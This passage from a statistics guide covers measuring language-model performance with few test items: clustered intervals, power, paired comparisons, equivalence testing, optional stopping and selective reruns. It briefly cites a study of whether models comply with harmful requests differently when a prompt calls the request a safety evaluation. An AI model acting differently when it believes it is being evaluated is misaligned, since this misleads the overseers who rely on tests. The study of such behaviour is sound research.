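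To fit the model, the computer draws many pairs of *θ* and *d* from these priors and weights each pair by the probability that it would produce the observed number of correct answers for every fact. It then resamples the pairs in proportion to their weights and takes the middle 95% of the resampled *θ* values as the interval. This interval always stays between 0 and 1 and allows for uncertainty about the correlation.

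Twenty facts contain little information about *d*, so the prior matters. Burnat and Davidson (2026) had 20 test items in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, and for this reason they decided against a model with random item effects as their main analysis. When they fitted a Bayesian one as a check, its intervals were narrower than those from their main method. They attribute this partly to the fast approximation they used, which understates the tails in small samples. The weighting method described above avoids this problem if it uses enough draws.

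| Calculation for 20 facts with three answers each | Interval at a score of 60% | Interval at a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| t interval on the fact averages | 39% to 81% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson, effective size 24 | 40% to 77% | cannot be computed |
| Wilson, effective size 21 (adjusted for few facts) | 39% to 78% | cannot be computed |
| Bootstrap that resamples facts | about 41% to 79% | 100% to 100% |
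| Wilson, counting 20 facts | 39% to 78% | 84% to 100% |
| Wilson, wrongly counting 60 answers | 47% to 71% | 94% to 100% |

For right-or-wrong answers, the adjusted Wilson interval has the best support and is easy to compute. An evaluator who would rather not estimate an effective size can put the number of facts into the Wilson formula. This makes almost no difference in the example, and it is conservative because the variance of the mean score with repeated answers can't be larger than with one answer per fact. When answers can earn partial credit and the score is well away from the extremes, the t interval is reasonable.

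### Perfect scores and zeros

If the model gets all 60 answers right, the lower Wilson limit simplifies to *n*/(*n* + 3.84). The limit is 84% with 20 facts and would be 94% if all 60 answers were independent. Clopper–Pearson limits are nearly the same, at 83% and 94%.

The pooled limit of 94% overstates the evidence about the population of facts, because it treats the 60 answers as if they were about 60 different facts. Three unanimous answers to every fact are strong evidence only about the 20 facts tested. Suppose the model always gets 90% of the facts in the population right and always gets the other 10% wrong. The evaluator then has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of drawing 20 facts that the model knows, in which case all 60 answers are correct. With 60 different facts, the chance of a perfect score would be only 0.2%.

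The effective sample size can't be calculated from a perfect score, because its numerator and denominator are both zero. With no variation in the data, the evaluator can't estimate the correlation between answers about the same fact and has to assume a value. The lower limit is 94% if the correlation is 0, 86% if it is 0.75 and 84% if it is 1. Nobody has found a correlation of 0 in practice. Without other evidence about the correlation, the cautious choice is to count facts and report 84%.

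A hierarchical model does give an interval, but the interval depends mostly on the prior. For 20 facts with three correct answers each, numerical integration of the model used by Bowyer and colleagues gives a lower limit of about 88%. A different prior for *d* could give a lower limit anywhere between 84% and 94% from the same answers.

The regularised cluster bootstrap does worse here than its coverage in simulations would suggest. The imaginary fact adds one wrong answer each time the computer draws it. Drawing it three times gives a score of 57 out of 60, so the lower limit is 95%, even higher than the pooled one. This is reasonable when answers are weakly correlated, as in Anglin's simulations, but not for facts. Adding two imaginary facts, one with three correct answers and one with three wrong ones, would give a lower limit of 86%, but Anglin did not test this.

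For a claim about only the 20 listed facts, 94% is the right lower bound. If the model's mean rate of correct answers on these facts is *m*, the probability that all 60 answers are correct is at most *m*⁶⁰, even if some facts are easier than others. That probability is less than 2.5% when *m* is below 94%. An evaluator can therefore report both figures, as long as the report says that 94% is the lower bound for this list and 84% is the lower bound for facts of this kind.

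The same applies in reverse when the count is zero. If a model follows none of 20 planted falsehoods in three attempts each, the interval for similar falsehoods runs from 0 to 16%, so it could still follow about one in six. Pooling all 60 answers would put the upper limit at 6%. The wider range is easy to overlook when the result is reassuring, such as when a model never behaves dangerously in a test. To bring the upper limit down to 5%, the evaluator would need no successes on 73 separately drawn facts.

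### Corrections in published studies

Researchers who fit regression models face the same shortage of independent units. Their software usually computes standard errors grouped by item and then compares the result with a normal distribution, which gives p-values that are too small when there are few items. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect.)

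In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) compared models' direct answers about who usually does a job or household task with the gender of the characters the models wrote for it. The study had 37,707 responses but only 22 jobs and tasks. On a scale from −2 (male) to +2 (female), the written characters were 0.72 points more male than the direct answers, with a standard error of 0.195 and a p-value of 0.0002.

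They checked this with a wild cluster bootstrap. This method first fits the model assuming no difference between the two kinds of response. For each of the 22 tasks, it then either flips the sign of all the task's leftover errors or leaves them unchanged, with equal probability. Adding the errors back gives an artificial dataset with no real difference. After 4,999 repetitions, the p-value is the share of artificial datasets with a test statistic at least as large as the real one.

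The corrected p-value was 0.0018, about eight times the original but still well below 0.05, so the conclusion held. A simpler correction, comparing the same statistic with a t distribution with 21 degrees of freedom, gives about 0.0014, which is most of the increase. The correction mattered more in a second check, where Kazemi and colleagues scored the direct answers on a coarser scale and the p-value rose from 0.044 to 0.053. They still treat the original scale as primary and the coarser one as a lower bound on the effect.

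A correction made a much larger difference for Burnat and Davidson, who tested whether models respond differently when a prompt describes the request as part of a safety evaluation. They used 20 requests, each in two wordings, and collected seven responses to each version. In one analysis, they tested whether further training had changed the description's effect on how often a model complied with harmful requests. Standard errors grouped by request gave a p-value of 0.025, while a bootstrap that resampled the 20 requests, refitted the statistical model and recomputed the test statistic each time gave 0.18.

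They kept the p-value of 0.025 as the main result. The estimated effect had the same sign in 99.5% of the resamples, and its median was close to the original estimate. They argue that the p-value rose because harmful responses were so rare that some resamples contained hardly any, which made the standard error in those resamples unstable. They describe this as a known weakness of the method with rare events and few clusters.

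The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that the p-value of 0.025 is right. In the further-trained model, only 8 of the 20 requests produced any harmful responses, and one request produced 29 of the 48. A resample leaves out that request 36% of the time. The original test uses the same kind of standard error, computed from the same uneven data, and it also assumes many clusters. Using a t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom would alone raise the p-value to about 0.037. The data support the direction of the effect better than they support any particular p-value. For refusals, which were common, the two methods gave similar p-values (0.050 and 0.062).

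Exact tests show how little a few informative items can establish. Burnat and Davidson also compared the further-trained model's harmful compliance when the prompt mentioned an evaluation and when it mentioned a live user. Fourteen requests showed no difference, and six showed less compliance under evaluation. A rank-based test gave a p-value of 0.024. But if each of the six differences were equally likely to go either way, all six would go the same way 1 time in 32, so an exact version of the test can't give a p-value below 0.031.

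With even fewer clusters, the corrections become so large that the result may be of little use. When the 20 invented facts came from five articles, the standard error was 13.8 points, and a normal interval runs from 33% to 87%. The t interval, with four degrees of freedom, runs from 22% to 98%, and the adjusted Wilson interval from 26% to 87%. With five articles, a wild cluster bootstrap that flips signs has only 32 possible patterns of signs, so its p-value can't fall below 0.06, however large the effect.

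## How many facts are needed to detect a difference?

Before collecting data, an evaluator can work out the *minimum detectable difference*, which is the smallest true difference that the test would detect with 80% power at a two-sided error rate of 5%. It is about 2.8 standard errors.

The test detects a difference only if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the evaluator repeated the evaluation many times, the estimates would scatter around the true difference, and 80% of them would lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% of the estimates to pass the test, the true difference therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. If it were only 1.96 standard errors, the test would miss it about half the time.

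Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model knows more than half of the facts in some trade. With 20 facts asked once each, the standard error in the invented evaluation is 11.0 points, so the minimum detectable difference is 31 points. Asking each fact three times lowers the minimum detectable difference to 28 points, so the model's true mean would have to be about 78% for the test to have 80% power. Unlimited answers per fact would lower it only to 27 points. Asking 60 different facts once each, which also takes 60 answers, would lower it to 18 points. These figures are approximate because the variance of right-or-wrong scores depends on the mean, but an exact binomial calculation for 20 facts asked once each gives a similar result, 30 points.

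### Two models tested on the same facts

Most evaluators want to compare two models, or one model before and after some training. If they ask both models about the same facts, they can do a *paired analysis*, in which they subtract one model's average from the other's for each fact and analyse the 20 differences.

For a fact on which model A has rate *p*<sub>A</sub> and model B has rate *p*<sub>B</sub>, the expected difference is *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>. The random variation in the two models' answers is independent, so the variances add up to *p*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>)/*K* + *p*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>)/*K*. Let *D* be the variance of *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub> across facts, and let *W*<sub>A</sub> and *W*<sub>B</sub> be the two within-fact variances. The law of total variance then gives

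variance of the mean difference = (*D* + *W*<sub>A</sub>/*K* + *W*<sub>B</sub>/*K*) / *n*

This has the same form as the variance of a single score, but *D* can be much smaller than the between-fact variance of either model:

*D* = *B*<sub>A</sub> + *B*<sub>B</sub> − 2 × covariance of the fact rates

If a fact is hard for both models, it lowers both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes its effect. The more the same facts are hard for both models, the larger the covariance and the smaller *D*. The answer noise doesn't cancel, because an unlucky answer from one model doesn't make an unlucky answer from the other more likely. Both models contribute noise, so the difference has twice as much of it as a single score.

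Suppose that both models in the invented evaluation have a between-fact variance of 0.18 and a within-fact variance of 0.06, and that *D* is 0.03. This implies a correlation of 0.92 between their fact rates, which might be realistic for the same model before and after a little extra training. With one answer per fact from each model, the variance of the estimated difference is (0.03 + 0.06 + 0.06)/20 = 0.0075. With three answers it is (0.03 + 0.02 + 0.02)/20 = 0.0035, so the interval is 32% narrower. If the evaluator had used a separate set of 20 facts for each model, the variance would have been 0.024 with one answer per fact and 0.020 with three, and the interval would have narrowed by only 9%.

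To find the number of facts for a given difference *δ*, the evaluator solves *δ* = 2.80 standard errors for *n*. In Miller's version,

*n* = 7.85 × (*D* + *W*<sub>A</sub>/*K* + *W*<sub>B</sub>/*K*) / *δ*²

where 7.85 is 2.80 squared (before rounding).

| Answers per fact from each model | Standard error with 20 facts | Minimum detectable difference with 20 facts | Facts needed to detect 10 points | Answers needed from each model |
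|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7 points | 24 points | 118 | 118 |
| 2 | 6.7 points | 19 points | 71 | 142 |
| 3 | 5.9 points | 17 points | 55 | 165 |
| 10 | 4.6 points | 13 points | 33 | 330 |
| Unlimited | 3.9 points | 11 points | 24 | unlimited |

Asking about each fact three times instead of once cuts the number of facts needed by more than half but takes 40% more answers in total. If adding facts takes no effort, it is still best to ask about each one once. With only 20 facts, no number of answers would be enough to detect a 10-point difference with 80% power.

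This limit applies to claims about facts of this kind. For a claim about only the 20 listed facts, *D* drops out of the calculation, and five answers per fact from each model would be enough to detect a 10-point difference. Both calculations compare two particular models, so a claim about the training methods behind them also needs several training runs.

Miller gives a similar example with 198 questions, in which going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Both models' rates are evenly spread between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5, so *D* should be 1/6 − 1/12 = 1/12, but Miller uses 1/9 because of an arithmetical slip. The corrected figures are 12.9 and 6.8 points. Miller also suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions, based on a calculation that 969 questions would detect a 3-point difference if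 answers didn't vary. That calculation contains the same slip, and the corrected number is 727.

### Corrections for 20 facts

The multiplier of 2.80 assumes that the standard error is known. If the evaluator estimates the standard error from the data and uses a t test, the multiplier rises to about 2.95 with 20 facts and about 3.15 with ten. The minimum detectable difference for 20 facts then becomes 26 points with one answer per fact and 17.5 points with three. The number of facts needed to detect a 10-point difference rises only from 118 to 120 with one answer per fact, and from 55 to 57 with three.

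The figure of 24 points for single answers has a larger problem: the variance it assumes is too small. When each model gives one right-or-wrong answer, the difference on a fact is 1, 0 or −1, and Wang shows that its variance equals the share of facts on which the models disagree minus the square of the mean difference. Two models that differ by 24 points must disagree on at least 24% of facts, so the variance must be at least 0.24 − 0.24², or about 0.18, but the example assumed 0.15. Allowing for this raises the minimum detectable difference to at least 28 points. The assumed variances are possible for true differences of up to 18 points, so the other main figures (17 points with three answers, and 118 or 55 facts to detect 10 points) are consistent with them.

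An exact test needs an even larger difference. The standard test for paired right-or-wrong answers is *McNemar's test*, which ignores the facts on which the models agree and tests whether the rest split more unevenly than coin tosses would. Chandrahas's library uses exact probabilities when there are fewer than 25 disagreements, which is always the case with 20 facts. If all the disagreements favour one model, five give a p-value of 0.063 and six give 0.031, so a result below 0.05 needs at least six. An 80% chance of seeing that many requires a true difference of about 37 points, even if the better model gets every fact right that the other does.

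For four disagreements in the same direction, the usual approximation to McNemar's test gives a significant result (p = 0.046), but the exact p-value is 0.125. The choice of test matters much less in large evaluations. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared five models on four benchmarks and checked the closest pairs with four tests. The tests led to different conclusions for only one of seven pairs, where the approximation gave p = 0.049 and the exact test gave p = 0.054.

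McNemar's test doesn't apply directly to averages of three answers. The evaluator can use a paired t test on the 20 differences, or a *permutation test*, which repeatedly flips the signs of randomly chosen differences and counts how often the resulting mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean. Chandrahas's library includes this test. Its formula for planning the number of items, however, assumes separate items for each model. For a change from 60% to 70%, it gives about 355 facts, three times as many as the paired calculation for single answers.

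### How much of the noise is answer noise in practice?

How much repetition helps a comparison depends on the size of *D* relative to the answer noise. Wang measured both for more than 100,000 pairs of models. The method, all-pairs comparison, computes the variance of the difference between every two models with results on the same questions. If there are several answers per question, it also splits this variance into data noise (*D*) and prediction noise (*W*<sub>A</sub> + *W*<sub>B</sub>). The plots leave out pairs that differ by more than five standard errors, because it is clear which of those models is better.

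With one answer per question, the paired variance is usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy of either model. We would expect this if both models had the same question rates and those rates followed the U-shaped beta distribution that Wang found to fit the data. Each model would then have a within-question variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/2, the two would add up to *p*(1 − *p*), and *D* would be zero. As a rule of thumb, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. For two models near 60%, detecting a 10-point difference would take 189 facts, each asked once. The invented example needs only 118 because its answers vary half as much as they would under the beta distribution.

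Prediction noise is usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise is typically less than half that from prediction noise. Wang illustrates the consequences with two models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems. The last column is calculated from Wang's standard errors, because a true difference just large enough to reach p < 0.05 would be detected only half the time.

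| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference that gives p < 0.05 | Difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 points | 11 points | about 15 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 points | 8 points | about 11 points |
| Paired, one answer | 4 points | 8 points | about 11 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points | about 3–6 points |

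The middle two rows are similar because, under the beta distribution, differences between questions and random variation between answers each make up half of the unpaired variance. Pairing removes most of the variance due to questions and averaging removes the variance due to answers, so using only one leaves about half of the total, while using both leaves very little.

Averaging helps most when the models being compared are similar. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model) on 500 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise. With one answer per task, the difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors, which isn't significant. Averaging each task's score over five successive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

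Averaging repeated answers helps much more in a paired comparison than on a single score, because answer noise makes up a larger share of the variance. In the invented evaluation, it makes up a quarter of the variance of a single answer's score (0.06 out of 0.24). In the paired comparison, subtracting the scores removes 0.33 of the 0.36 of variance that comes from differences between facts, but all the answer noise remains and then makes up 80% of the variance (0.12 out of 0.15).

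The balance between prediction noise and data noise also depends on temperature. Wang finds that prediction noise tends to be larger at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. On CRUXEval, it was larger at 0.8 but not at 0.2, so repeated answers would help a comparison much less at 0.2.

These patterns have exceptions. When models score close to chance on a multiple-choice test such as MMLU, the paired noise is nearer to what two unrelated models would produce. Wang studied only evaluations that score answers for correctness, and didn't adjust for questions that come in groups. Most of the detailed examples are about code and mathematics, and recalling a single fact probably involves less answer noise.

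### More facts or more answers in a comparison

When each new fact costs *F* and each answer costs *A*, the method used for a single score also gives the best number of answers for a comparison. If *W* is the same for both models,

best *K* = √[(*W*/*D*) × (*F*/*A*)]

The only change is that *D* replaces *B*. If adding a fact takes as much effort as collecting 27 answers, three answers per fact are best for a single score, but about seven from each model are best for the comparison. For the comparison, a second answer is worthwhile once a fact takes more effort than one answer, and a third once it takes more effort than three. For a single score, those thresholds were 6 and 18 answers.

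This depends heavily on *D*, which is hard to guess in advance. If training makes a model completely forget one fact in ten and leaves the other fact rates unchanged, the mean falls by 10 points, but the change is 100 points for some facts and zero for the rest, so *D* is 0.1 − 0.1² = 0.09 instead of 0.03. The evaluator would then need 165 facts with one answer each or 103 with three, and repetition would narrow the interval by only 21%. At the other extreme, Wang imagines two models with success rates of 60% and 61% on every question. *D* is then zero, so enough answers would make even this one-point difference significant, whether or not it is large enough to matter.

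An evaluator can estimate *D* from a pilot with several answers per fact but, as with *B*, has to subtract the answer noise. In the invented comparison with three answers, the differences between fact averages have a variance of 0.07, more than twice the true *D*. Wang tested the correction on MATH500 with five answers per question. Without it, the estimate of *D* was off by about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions, because adding questions doesn't remove a bias present in every question.

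Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) recommend far more answers than this. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, they conclude that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many common measures. They fitted statistical models to datasets of human ratings, mostly of offensive or toxic text, and simulated two AI models. One drew its responses from the same distribution as the human raters, while the other had its average response to each item shifted up or down by a random amount.

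For a fixed total number of responses, Homan and colleagues often got the lowest p-values with 100 responses per item. In one simulation based on toxicity ratings, 20 items with 100 responses each, or 2,000 responses in total, were enough for significance. With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 responses per item. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), which used another dataset, a different resampling method reduced the number of responses required per item from 100 to 40 in one case.

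The disagreement with the advice for facts comes mostly from the study's main measure, which is the absolute difference between the model's average response and the average human rating for each item, averaged over items. The worse model's responses are shifted up on some items and down on others, so its overall mean barely changes. With few responses per item, random error makes both models look far from the human average on every item, so a small shift adds little to the measured distance from that average. Adding items doesn't remove this error, because absolute differences are never negative and so can't cancel out.

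For a mean success rate, the expected difference between the models doesn't depend on *K*, and errors on different facts cancel. The recommendation of 100 responses therefore doesn't apply to the usual evaluation of facts. It could apply if the evaluator wanted to measure how far a model's rate on each fact is from a target, regardless of direction. Homan and colleagues also found that another measure, the share of items on which one model is closer to the human average, generally benefits more from extra items than from extra responses.

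### What happens when power is low

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, brought this kind of calculation to wide attention in language research. They estimated the minimum detectable difference for several tests in GLUE, then a popular benchmark, and compared it with the improvements researchers were reporting. On the smallest test, with 147 examples, a new model would have had to beat the best existing one by 5.3 points for the difference to be reliably detected, but the average reported improvement was 1.7. Two tests with about 1,700 and 1,800 examples were also too small. They estimated that only 46% of the published comparisons they examined had adequate power.

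Studies in which people rate texts can also be too small to detect small differences reliably. The most common design at a large 2019 conference had three raters for each of 100 items. With typical variation, this design could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. Suppose the true difference in the invented comparison is 5 points and the evaluator collects three answers per fact. The test detects the difference only about 13% of the time. An estimate must be at least 11.6 points to be significant, so every significant result in the right direction is more than twice the true difference. About 2% of significant results are in the wrong direction. If researchers publish only their significant results, readers will see only exaggerated estimates.

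For complicated designs, Card and colleagues recommend estimating power by simulation. The researcher assumes a true difference and realistic variances, generates thousands of artificial datasets, runs the planned test on each, and counts how often the test detects the difference. They advise trying a range of assumptions and warn against computing power afterwards from the observed difference, because this adds no information beyond the p-value. For example, a p-value of exactly 0.05 always gives a power of about 50%.

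Differences are also hard to detect in safety testing, where the behaviour of interest may be rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers one model that responds unsafely to 1% of prompts and another that does so for 0.5%. With separate samples for each model, eight published test suites would have had between 15% and 59% power to detect this difference, and reaching 80% would take 4,670 prompts per model. Showing that one model's rate is below some limit is easier, and some of the same suites are large enough to do it.

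### When can an evaluator say that there is no difference?

A test that compares two models on 20 facts, with three answers per fact, would miss a true 10-point difference more than six times in ten. With one answer per fact, it would miss the difference even more often. A non-significant result is therefore likely whether the true difference is zero or 10 points, so it doesn't show that the training had no effect.

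To support a claim of no important difference, the evaluator needs an *equivalence test*. They first choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. The usual procedure is TOST ("two one-sided tests"). The evaluator uses one test to try to rule out a difference above the margin and the other to try to rule out a difference below minus the margin, and may claim equivalence only if both succeed. With a 5% error rate for each test, this is the same as requiring the whole 90% interval for the difference to lie within the margin, which is how *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) states the rule.

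The burden of proof is now on the claim of equivalence, so small evaluations can't pass by being uninformative. In the invented comparison with three answers per fact, the 90% interval extends about 10.2 points on either side of the estimate. With a margin of 10 points, the evaluation would typically fail even if the observed difference were exactly zero. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence when the models really are equal, the evaluator needs

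*n* = 8.56 × (*D* + *W*<sub>A</sub>/*K* + *W*<sub>B</sub>/*K*) / margin²

where 8.56 is (1.645 + 1.282)². This gives 60 facts with three answers each, or 129 with one. With a margin of 5 points, the numbers are 240 and 514. If the true difference is 3 points instead of zero, the 10-point margin takes 89 facts with three answers each.

The choice of margin can determine whether two models count as equivalent. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* compared variants of a language model's internal design by their prediction loss. Only 5 of 10 pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, but all 10 were with a margin of 0.03. The evaluator therefore has to choose the margin before seeing the results, for a reason unrelated to them. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human raters typically disagree with one another by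 more than that. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which tests whether shrinking a model has harmed it, preregistered a rule that failing to find a difference would not count as equivalence.

A difference can be statistically significant and still lie within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models' performance on English and Korean versions of the same puzzles, with 900 matched puzzles per model and a margin of 10 points. All 12 models passed the equivalence test, including four whose scores differed significantly between the languages, by at most 4.8 points.

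Pairing answers by question also helps when testing for equivalence. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested whether eight high-scoring models were equivalent within 5 points on 62 questions, but it used a t test for independent samples. If some questions were harder for all the models, a paired test would have given narrower intervals from the same answers.

An evaluator who can't justify a particular margin can report the smallest margin that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. This margin is the size of the observed difference plus 1.645 standard errors. Sutradhar and Roger reported a four-point difference between 100 and 500 documents per fact. Suppose that their two models faced the same 80 facts and had the variances of the invented comparison. With eight answers per fact, the standard error of the difference would be 2.4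 points. The four-point gain would not be significant, but the smallest supported margin would be 7.9 points, so the data could not rule out a gain of almost that size from the extra documents. Detecting a true four-point gain with 80% power would take about 221 facts.

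## What goes wrong when data are added after seeing the result?

Few evaluators start with the 221 facts needed to detect a four-point gain. Suppose a researcher wants to show that a model's mean score on some kind of fact differs from 50%. They ask the model about 20 facts, once each, and get p = 0.08. Hoping more data will settle the matter, they write another 20 facts and test again on all 40. If p is still above 0.05, they add 20 more and retest, stopping as soon as p falls below 0.05.

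This is *optional stopping*. A test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time if the researcher runs it once. Here, a significant result ends the study and any other result leads to another try, so each try adds another chance of a false positive. If the first 20 facts had given p = 0.03, the researcher would have stopped and reported that, so the error rate has to include studies that end at the first test.

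Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 how repeated testing raises the false positive rate. When there is no real difference and the looks are equally spaced, repeated 5% tests give a false positive about 8% of the time with two looks and 14% with five. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives 19% for ten looks and 53% for a thousand. With no limit on the number of looks, a significant result is eventually certain. The rate for two looks is lower than the 9.75% for two tests on separate data because, as the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* explains, the second test reuses the data from the first.

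*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding data after seeing the result also makes intervals less reliable. If the true mean is 50%, the nominal 95% interval at the end of a five-look study misses it 14% of the time.

These rates assume that the researcher continues after any non-significant result. A researcher who adds 20 facts only once, and only if p is between 0.05 and 0.10, has a false-positive rate of just under 6%. But once p is 0.08, adding 20 facts will bring it below 0.05 about 15% of the time even if there is no real difference.

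Pocock uses a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma to show how much a result can change as data are added. The trial was analysed at five points. At the first, tumours had responded in 3 of 14 patients on one combination and 5 of 11 on the other. By the third, the response rates were almost equal (18 of 40 and 17 of 36). At the fifth, they were 23 of 67 and 31 of 59 (p = 0.04). Pocock calls this difference interesting but inconclusive, because the 5% threshold assumes a single test. In his survey of 40 cancer trials, 33 had interim analyses of their results. Of the 38 trials with information about stopping rules, 22 had none.

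### New facts or more answers?

The researcher with p = 0.08 could instead ask about the same 20 facts twice more. This raises the false-positive rate less than adding 20 new facts does, because the second test result is more strongly correlated with the first.

The *information* in an estimate is one divided by its variance. The first look's share of the final information is therefore the final variance divided by the first variance. In the invented evaluation, 20 facts with one answer each give a variance of 0.24/20 = 0.012. Increasing the number of facts to 40 lowers the variance to 0.006, so the first look's share is 0.006/0.012, or 50%. Collecting three answers to each of the original 20 facts instead lowers the variance only to 0.010, so the first look's share is 0.010/0.012, or 83%.

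The correlation between the two test statistics is the square root of this share. This is because the covariance between the first and final estimates equals the final variance, and dividing by both standard errors leaves the square root. With no real difference, each look is significant 5% of the time, so

false-positive rate = 5% + 5% − probability that both looks are significant

The last term comes from the normal distribution for two correlated variables.

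| What the researcher adds | Information already in the first look | Correlation between looks | Both looks significant | False-positive rate | Interval narrower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 new facts, one answer each | 50% | 0.71 | 1.7% | 8.3% | 29% |
| Two more answers to each of the same 20 facts | 83% | 0.91 | 3.1% | 6.9% | 9% |

Extra answers about the same facts inflate the error rate less than new facts do because they add less information. They raise it by 1.9 percentage points instead of 3.3, but they narrow the interval by less than a third as much and take twice as many answers. After a near miss, they are more likely than new facts to produce a false positive. Starting from p = 0.08 with no real difference, two more answers per fact bring p below 0.05 about 19% of the time, compared with 15% for new facts. This is because if the model scored well only because the 20 facts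 happened to be easy, it will tend to score well on them again, and only new facts would reduce that advantage.

The 7% false-positive rate also depends on what the researcher measures. In the paired comparison of two similar models, most of the variance comes from the answers, so a first look with one answer per fact provides only 47% of the information that three answers per fact would. This raises the false-positive rate to 8.4%, about the same as when the researcher doubles the number of facts. These rates apply only when the fact is the unit of analysis. Pooling the 60 answers gives a false-positive rate of about 22%, even with a single look.

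### Rerunning only the failures

Evaluators sometimes look at individual facts instead of the overall p-value. Asking again after a wrong answer seems fair because the error might be bad luck, while a correct answer seems to need no checking.

Suppose the model has a 50% chance of being right on every fact. Half the facts pass at the first attempt and keep their score of 1. The evaluator asks about each of the others twice more and averages all three answers. The first answer was wrong and the other two are each right half the time, so these facts average 1/3. The overall score is

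0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 67%

If the evaluator takes the majority of the three answers instead, a failed fact passes only if both new answers are correct, which has probability 1/4. The score is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/4 = 62.5%. Both figures are too high because the new answers can raise the mark of a fact that failed by chance but can't lower the mark of one that passed by chance.

| Treatment of facts | Score if every fact rate is 50% | Score in the invented evaluation (true mean 60%) |
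|---|---|---|
| One answer each, no reruns | 50% | 60% |
| Failures: average of three answers | 67% | 64% |
| Failures: majority of three answers | 62.5% | 63% |
| Failures: replaced by one new answer | 75% | 66% |
| Failures: correct if any of three answers is | 87.5% | 69% |
| Every fact: average of three answers | 50% | 60% |

Asking about every fact three times and averaging the results removes the bias, because lucky passes are as likely to be corrected as unlucky failures. Taking the majority result for every fact also treats passes and failures alike, but it estimates a different quantity. A fact with a pass rate of 0.8 passes by majority 90% of the time, and one with a pass rate of 0.4 does so only 35% of the time.

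If an evaluation collects two more answers only when the first is wrong, then averages all three, the expected score for a fact with rate *p* rises by (1 − *p*) × 2*p*/3. Averaged over facts, this bias is two thirds of the within-fact variance. It doesn't depend on the number of facts, so a larger evaluation gives a narrower interval around the same wrong value.

Applying the same rerun rule to two models can still bias the comparison. Suppose one model always gets the same 60% of facts right and the rest wrong, while another has a 60% chance on every fact. Their true means are equal, but rerunning each wrong answer twice and averaging the three results leaves the first at 60% and raises the second to 76%, because its answers vary more. In safety tests, selective reruns can make a model look safer than it is. If a model misbehaves half the time and the evaluator reruns only the alarming answers,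 again averaging three results for each, the measured rate falls from 50% to 33%.

Some benchmarks have explicit rules against this. *Async-RBench* (2026), which runs each agent three times on 200 tasks in each mode, allows reruns only for documented infrastructure faults and never selects the best of several valid attempts. *SWE-PolyVision* (2026) has a similar rule and keeps records of any attempt it replaces, so a reader could check which runs the researchers discarded.

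Even technical retries may bias the results. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes software that retries a failed request up to three times. Each retry draws a fresh sample from the model, and the saved results don't record the retries. This is harmless if the failures are unrelated to the content, but if long answers time out more often, the retries favour short ones.

Rerunning failures is legitimate when the question is whether a system can succeed within several attempts. *OmicsBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on bioinformatics, lets agents retry subtasks on which they scored below a threshold. Between 15% and 24% of subtasks reached the threshold on the first attempt, and between 22% and 34% within three. *OmicsBench* reports both figures, so readers can distinguish first-attempt ability from success after retries. It also leaves out subtasks graded only by multiple choice, because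 the agents tended to guess their way through the options.

Rerunning only the answers known to be wrong can't lower a model's accuracy, because no correct answer is retried. Somebody using the model normally has no answer key to show which answers need another try, and *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that a second attempt can spoil a correct answer as well as fix a wrong one. On development questions, accuracy rose by 4.8 points when the model retried the answers an automatic detector had flagged, but fell by 2.7 points when it retried equally many answers chosen at random. On the 1,319 test questions, the best policy raised accuracy only from 27.8% to 29.0%, which wasn't significant.

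### Effects that shrink after an early stop

Optional stopping also exaggerates the effects that researchers report. In the invented evaluation, the true mean is 60% and the standard error with one answer per fact is 11.0 points. The score at the first look has to reach 71.5% to be significantly above 50%. This happens about 15% of the time, and the average score in those cases is 77%. A researcher who stops there therefore reports a difference of 27 points on average, when the true difference is 10.

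If the researcher otherwise continues to 40 facts, the average over all such studies is about 61%, so the overall bias is small. The studies that continue come out slightly too low, which offsets most of the excess from those that stop early. But a reader usually sees one study, not the average.

*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) reports an interim result that later shrank. The study tested whether an agent that fixes Python bugs does better on a second attempt when it has information about its first. At an interim analysis, one version of this memory showed a gain of 18.6 points, with an interval from 9.0 to 29.9 and a corrected p-value of 0.007. The researchers then completed all 75 planned tasks. The final gains for the different versions ranged from 5.5 to 9.9 points, and the data couldn't distinguish a modest gain from none.

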